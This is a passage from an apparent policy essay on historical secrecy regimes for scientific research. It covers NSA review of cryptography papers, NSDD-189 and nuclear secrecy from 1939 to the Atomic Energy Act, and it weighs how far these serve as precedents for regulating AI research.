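Government agencies also applied official pressure. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his own encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason, and withdrew the order that June after protests. In 1980 the NSA told NSF that publishing the likely results of two research proposals would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the applicants, Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, seek NSA funding instead. NSF funded both proposals, but Adleman's grant required him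 to show NSF any results that might need to be secret and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing.

A nine-member group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because it felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. Authors who disliked the agency's suggestions could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge directly applicable to real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

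By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found the voluntary system still in effect. The NSA had asked for few changes, and academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting damage, contrary to what Davida had feared.

The arrangement lasted because it required so little of researchers, so its survival is weak evidence that review kept anything important secret. Researchers who expected objections could choose not to send their papers, and the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" would slip through. Secrecy also harmed security, since businesses needed good encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage.

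By 1996 much of the argument was about products. Most encryption systems with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the US list of munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the 56-bit government standard had 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit system. The limit was controversial, but an official could check the length of a key without deciding whether the research behind a product was basic.

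The government meanwhile settled its policy on research in general. The White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (December 1982) ordered a review to produce rules for "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), did not adopt this middle category. Under the directive, the products of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant.

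The directive's definition of "fundamental" research covers both basic and applied research, as long as scientists ordinarily publish and share the results. That condition is much easier to check than a researcher's motives. It also gives universities a reason to refuse secrecy clauses, since research with limits on sharing its results does not qualify. Stanford University's guidance *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025) still relies on the 1985 definition.

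But the directive allows other restrictions under "applicable U.S. Statutes", which Congress can change. COGR, an association of research universities, notes that Congress later moved all satellites, including research satellites, out of the Commerce Department's system of export controls. A university team could therefore face new restrictions without changing its research.

### Nuclear secrecy before and after the bomb

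Physicists tried to impose secrecy on themselves in 1939, before any government asked them to. Chemists in Berlin had just discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If fission released more neutrons, these might split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. To keep it going, at least one neutron from each fission must cause another:

minimum share of neutrons that must cause fission = 1 / neutrons released per fission

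Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, so at least 40% of them must cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction. If the number were 1.1, the share would be 91%, and a chain reaction would be almost hopeless. A government could therefore learn from a single measurement whether the idea was worth pursuing.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists to keep such measurements from Nazi Germany. Under the plan Weart describes in *Scientists with a secret*, physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first responded "Nuts!" but agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists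 supported the plan.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Joliot believed in open science, and the team doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted by a few refugees. If others published first, the French might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate American news release had made them think the main facts were already leaking. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

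The next attempt, in 1940, worked. Fermi, under pressure from colleagues, held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made carbon suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that pointed the way to plutonium, a bomb material. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged for journal editors to send doubtful papers on fission to a committee of scientists. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary.

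The danger had become obvious since 1939, because German troops were defeating France. The organisers also now had a position in the National Research Council, and they promised authors eventual credit. Even so, two Berkeley physicists published an important step towards plutonium that same month, because they had not seen its connection with fission.

Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon, instead of keeping it secret, might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The British also neglected carbon, so the secrecy misled an ally too. Secrecy also reduced scientific publishing. TIME reported during the war that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one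 for lack of new non-secret research.

After the war, Congress took over deciding which nuclear information to restrict. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted "related technical information". Legislators found the two too hard to separate, so the final Act of 1946 controlled nearly all of both. Its category of "Restricted Data" covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their materials, or using those materials to generate power. Westover and Sheffield similarly accept some unnecessary restrictions in their proposed definition of capabilities activities to avoid leaving a loophole.

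Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In principle, a scientist could make a discovery and then not be allowed to possess it. The rules kept industry from getting information it needed for nuclear power, and in 1954 Congress loosened them. Officials could now release information if doing so posed no "undue risk", and companies could get permits to use some of the information that remained secret.

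The category still exists, but the government has had mixed success enforcing it against private individuals and companies. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 copies of an issue and cut several sentences about the hydrogen bomb from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, refused to drop an article on the same subject. The government won a temporary court order against publication, then abandoned the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists calls the power to classify private work "constitutionally questionable". The government last used it in 2001, to classify information about a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

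### Why these cases are an imperfect guide to AI

Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the review system used for cryptography might not suit other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The twelve conferences in Roytburg and Miller's sample published about 17,000 papers a year. If reviewers objected to the same share as the NSA did, two in 46, they would have to settle disputes over about 740 papers a year. The NSA also understood cryptography because it made and broke codes itself, whereas government AI institutes test frontier models but do not build them.

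Secrecy also has different consequences for an AI company. University physicists who withheld a paper gave up credit and might lose a job to someone who published. A company that withholds a cheaper training method gives up little, because it can keep using the method and keeps an advantage over its rivals. NSDD-189 would not settle disputes about such work, because it covers federally funded research and explicitly distinguishes it from proprietary research.

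The physicists and Congress could at least name the subject they wanted to protect, whether fission or the production of plutonium. AI has no obvious counterpart to such a subject, just as it has none to the lists of dangerous microbes. Mistakes also have different consequences. An official who wrongly calls a fusion project basic research may delay the public from learning that it is failing, while a regulator who wrongly exempts a large AI training project as safety research may allow the more capable model that the rule was supposed to delay.

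Most of these rules controlled what scientists could publish or how they got funding, while many proposals for pacing AI would limit the research itself. Even the Atomic Energy Act forbids only sharing Restricted Data with anyone who lacks permission, not creating it. A closer precedent comes from the 1960s, when the US Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop private research on using centrifuges to enrich uranium, and all four complied. But the commission had issued the permits for that research, whereas AI companies have not needed a government's permission to begin theirs.
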